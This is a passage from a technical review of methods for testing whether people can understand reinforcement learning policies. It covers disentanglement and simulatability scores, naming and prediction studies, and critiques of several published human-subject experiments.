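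The weakest test is to train a new guesser on recorded episodes. Success shows that the behaviour carries the information, but not that people can read it, because a new network with the same inputs can find the same one-centimetre signal.

It is better to limit the guesser deliberately. The designer can hide variables that a camera wouldn't show, cut episodes short or blur the measurements. Blurring should use one random error for the whole episode, because a person who misjudges an angle may misjudge it the same way throughout. If the designer adds a new error to every frame instead, the guesser can average the errors away. Take the robot whose two codes differ only by a 1-degree lean, which a person can hardly see. If the error in each frame is typically 5 degrees, the guesser's estimate after 100 frames is off by only about 0.5 degrees, and it picks the right code 84% of the time. After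 400 frames it is right 98% of the time.

If a limited guesser fails, people will probably fail too. People may also fail where the guesser succeeds, because the designer had to guess what people's limits are.

### Scoring the neurons

Disentanglement scores test the network's internals instead of its behaviour. Wang and colleagues, who turn each neuron's responses into rules with a decision tree, use three of them. The *variance* score measures how much a neuron's response fluctuates while the robot follows one rule, so lower is better. The *mutual information gap*, which shows whether a single neuron represents a rule, is

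gap = [I(best neuron; rule) − I(next-best neuron; rule)] / H(rule)

*Modularity* takes each neuron in turn and asks whether it represents a single rule. With K rules, it is

modularity = 1 − Σ I(neuron; other rule)² / [(K − 1) × I(neuron; its best rule)²]

Both formulas also correct for overlap between rules, which makes no difference in this example. Suppose a policy balances a pole, and the rules are "the pole leans left" and "the pole swings clockwise". Each is true half the time, independently of the other, so each has an entropy of 1 bit. Neuron 1 tracks the lean perfectly. Neuron 2 tracks the swing perfectly, but the strength of its response also predicts the lean correctly nine times in ten.

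| Information (bits) | Leans left | Swings clockwise |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Gap | 0.47 | 1 |

The average gap is 0.73. Neuron 1 has a modularity of 1 and neuron 2 has 1 − 0.53² = 0.72, an average of 0.86. If neuron 2 stopped tracking the lean, both scores would be 1. They would also be 1 if the lean rule were "the torso is more than 1.5 degrees from vertical", which nobody could see. The scores measure how neatly the network divides work between its neurons, not whether a person would recognise the divisions.

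Wang and colleagues tested six types of small network on a pendulum, a running robot and a car that had to stay in its lane. They compared the scores with the size of the extracted rules, measured by the number of rules per neuron, their length and the number of new symbols they introduce. Earlier experiments had linked explanation size to people's response times and satisfaction. The table gives the range of rank correlations across the three measures of size, where 1 means that a better score always went with smaller rules.

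| Task | Information gap | Modularity | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.43 to 0.51 | −0.11 to 0.16 | −0.15 to 0.04 |
| Running robot | 0.42 to 0.50 | 0.17 to 0.18 | 0.44 to 0.51 |
| Driving | 0.66 to 0.77 | 0.26 to 0.31 | 0.31 to 0.37 |

The information gap is the most consistent of the three, although variance did about as well on the running robot. The driving results look best, but they come from only six networks, so even 0.77 is not significant at the usual 5% level. The rule sizes also come from the same trees that define the scores, so some agreement is expected.

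### Scoring a policy as a program

Kohler and colleagues score whole policies, again without participants. They measure *simulatability*, or how easily a person can work out a policy's action from the state, with two proxies. They use the time a computer needs to choose one action as a proxy for the effort of following a single decision, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole program. As with the maze trees, a policy can score well on one measure and badly on the other, because a single decision uses only one branch.

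These measurements mean little if one policy runs on optimised matrix software and another doesn't. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfold" each policy into plain Python that performs one operation at a time. For example, a linear policy for a car in a valley becomes three weighted sums and a few lines that pick the largest. They trained about 40,000 simple policies to imitate expert networks. The simple policies were linear formulas, ordinary decision trees, trees that test weighted sums, and small neural networks.

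The results agree with earlier user studies in two respects. Those studies found trees easier to understand than models built from equations, and the unfolded trees were faster than the neural networks. The studies also found that a model's size matters. The scores of the unfolded programs varied with size, whereas before unfolding, policies of one type scored nearly the same whatever their size. When measured by program size, however, a neural network could beat a tree with a similar number of parameters. This fits Zachary Lipton's argument that a compact network can be easier to take in than a deep tree, but it doesn't show that people find it easier. Nobody read the new programs, so the agreement with the user studies covers broad types of policy, not individual policies.

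More readable policies did not generally earn lower returns. In a lunar landing task, policies could become simpler up to a point without losing return, and a small neural network offered the best compromise. In the video game Pong, a tree offered the best compromise, and the more complex programs failed to solve the game. No simple policy of any type solved Seaquest, a game with 180 state variables. The number of state variables was the best predictor of both scores.

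A designer could check whether an information penalty simplifies a policy by using this method to distil policies trained at several values of λ, then comparing the programs that imitate their policies equally well. But a program gets almost the same score whether its variables are called "height" and "speed" or "feature 13" and "feature 7".

### Asking people to name the codes

The simplest test for a policy with a latent code is to show people several episodes for each code and ask them to give the code a short name. The names alone are weak evidence that people can read the codes, because people can name almost anything and may give several codes the same vague name, such as "moves oddly". A second group should therefore try to match the names to new episodes. With five equally common codes, random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

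Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, run a similar test with language models instead of people. One model explains a policy's program in words, and another tries to rebuild the program from the explanation. Deliberately obscured versions of programs that play a real-time strategy game consistently scored lower than the originals. The test takes little effort and can identify an unreadable program early, but a language model may succeed with code that most people could not follow.

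Even an accurate name for a behaviour leaves out details. A person may recognise "goes round the left side" every time and still not know when the robot will turn.

### Asking people to predict

In the strongest test, people predict what the agent will do in episodes they haven't seen. Earlier studies have already used most of the parts of such a test. In *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (2024), participants saw five random starting states and predicted which goal the robot would reach, if any. They also predicted its actions in a separate task, because someone can know where a robot is going without knowing its next move. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gave people a policy for balancing a pole on a cart and asked what it would do in five states. In *Generating Plans that Predict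 Themselves* (2018), each participant worked with a robot whose planner was designed to be predictable and, as a control, with one whose planner was merely optimal, in an order that varied between participants.

For a policy trained with an information term, the test could go as follows:

1. Train ten policies with the term and ten with λ = 0, using the same network, inputs and training time. Choose a λ that leaves the returns close, or report the difference.
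2. Assign each participant at random to one policy, without saying which kind it is. Those with a λ = 0 policy are the control group.
3. Show everyone the same number of example episodes, with each goal or code equally often, and check that they understand the task.
4. Play new episodes from new starting states and pause them at fixed points. At each pause, ask for the next action and for the probability of each goal, with "none of these" among the options.
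5. Score the answers against what the agent goes on to do.

Using ten policies of each kind guards against one unusually clear or confusing network skewing the results. Showing each kind to a separate group requires more participants than showing everyone both, but it prevents habits learned from one kind from affecting predictions about the other.

Asking people for probabilities shows whether they are sure or guessing. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023) paid 120 people a bonus based on the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcome. With two goals, a person who gives the right one 80% scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, while an even split scores 0.5. The skill score is the relative improvement over the even split, here 1 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.84. Giving the wrong goal 80% yields a skill score of −1.56,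 so a person who is guessing does better on average with an even split.

The same answers can replace the posterior network in Barber and Agakov's bound. If the two goals are equally likely, an answer of 80% for the right one scores 1 + log₂ 0.8 = 0.68 bits. The average score over people and episodes estimates how much information people extract. A new guesser's score on the same episodes shows how much more was available. A single answer of 0% for the true goal would make the average minus infinity, so the scoring needs a minimum probability of, say, 1%.

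With codes, prediction accuracy alone can mislead. People can predict a control policy that ignores its code and always goes left with 100% accuracy, but a policy that follows its code nine times in ten with only 90%. Half of each group should therefore make predictions without seeing the code. In this example, accuracy without the code would fall to 50% for the policy that follows it and stay at 100% for the control. This is less of a problem with goals, because both kinds of policy have to pursue all of them.

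Suppose the designer wants to detect a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%, each participant answers 20 questions, and people's true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The study then needs about 34 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, and more if the networks within a group differ much.

A test should ask participants to predict the policy's actions, not just to give their opinion of the explanation. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people predicted an agent's actions from various explanations. They did better with a decision tree than with either of two text versions, but rated one of those texts more useful than the tree. The ranking also depended on the reader, since people with little experience of computer science predicted better with that text.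 A test should therefore recruit the kind of people who will use the policy.

### What people have actually read

No published study seems to have run such a test on a reinforcement learning policy trained with an information term. The studies of legible motion used an explicit model of the observer instead, and the five people who played with game-trained codes controlled the agent without having to predict it. *First Contact* (2022), which also concerns control, maximises mutual information to train interfaces that translate a person's commands into actions. Twelve people used these interfaces to steer a cursor, and they got the most reward with the one that had the highest information score. This is encouraging, but people can learn to steer something by trial and error without being able to predict what it does on its own.

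The closest study of whether people can read the result comes from imitation learning. In *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling*, Paleja, Silva and colleagues (2019) model how different people schedule tasks. The model learns a code for each person, and an information term ties that code to the person's decisions, using the same squared-error guess as InfoRL. The model is a soft decision tree, which they convert into an ordinary one after training by keeping a single yes-or-no question at each branch.

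Twenty university students worked out the outputs of such a tree and of a neural network from given inputs. They were faster and more accurate with the tree and rated it easier to understand, all by statistically significant margins. But the study didn't compare training with and without the information term, so it can't show whether the term helped. Converting the model to an ordinary tree raised its accuracy in predicting people's decisions from 96.1% to 99.7% on an artificial scheduling task, but lowered it from 88.2% to 77.7% on a taxi task based on decision rules collected from people.

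*An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) did vary information directly, but in explanations of a reward function rather than in a policy. In one experiment, every square of a 5 × 5 grid had a reward between −1 and 1. Participants saw a heat map that merged the squares into one to eight regions. The map's *complexity* is the mutual information between squares and regions, and its *distortion* is the average squared error when predicting a square's reward from its region.

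An information bottleneck produces maps with the least distortion for their complexity, so distortion normally falls as complexity rises. To separate the two, the researchers added maps optimised for something irrelevant, such as a square's horizontal position. These maps divide the grid into vertical strips and can be as complex as the bottleneck maps, but they contain less information about the reward.

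Fifty-one people took part in the grid experiment. Another 47 did a version in which the reward depended on how blue a colour was, and they had to collect coloured samples along a path. After excluding people who failed attention checks or left answers incomplete, the researchers analysed 45 in each. Every participant saw one map for a smoothly varying reward and one for an irregular reward, and then did three things:

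- *Ranking.* They ordered a set of features by importance. The score is the number of pairwise comparisons shared with the true order, divided by the number that appear in either. With three features and one pair reversed, it is 2/4.
- *Path.* They drew the path they thought would earn the most. The score runs from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best.
- *Workload.* They rated their effort on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire.

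| Reward function | Ranking and distortion | Path and distortion | Workload and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, smooth | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Grid, irregular | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colours, smooth | −0.47 | Weak, not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, irregular | −0.40 | Weak, not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

The figures are rank correlations. When the researchers combined the two reward functions in each experiment and allowed for differences between individuals, the link between workload and complexity became significant in both experiments. The link between path and distortion remained significant in the grid experiment but not in the colour experiment (p = 0.12).

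These results support using information to choose how detailed an explanation should be. Sanneman and colleagues suggest finding the highest complexity that a user can tolerate and then minimising distortion. The colour experiment also shows how a test of understanding can fail. Some participants found the best path by luck even when their map gave no information. Participants also had to translate between the map and a separate grid where they drew the path, whereas in the grid experiment the map covered the squares themselves.

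For comparison, *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) tested people's understanding of a policy produced without an information objective. The method trains a network on reward alone and then fits a simpler model to imitate it. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the network reduces each screen to 16 numbers, and a decision tree chooses the action by comparing some of them with thresholds. Fifty people received the tree and four game states, worked out the tree's action in each state, and then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

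The study gives little support for Qian and colleagues' conclusion that their method preserves human comprehension and trust. They present accuracy, response times and trust ratings as charts without a written analysis, and they had no control group. The 16 numbers have no names, so a participant could answer all four questions correctly without knowing whether Ms. Pac-Man was chasing a pellet or fleeing a ghost. The published questions also may not match the published tree, because they give values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, while the worked example for that tree has values below 12.

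The imitation can also mislead a reader. In Ms. Pac-Man, the tree's return nearly matched that of the network it imitated. For one lunar lander, however, the tree chose the same action as the original network in 78% of states but earned only 45.6% of the network's return. A logistic regression chose the same action in 73% of states but earned 198.4% of the network's return. Someone who had learned either model perfectly would mispredict the original network's action in about a quarter of states.
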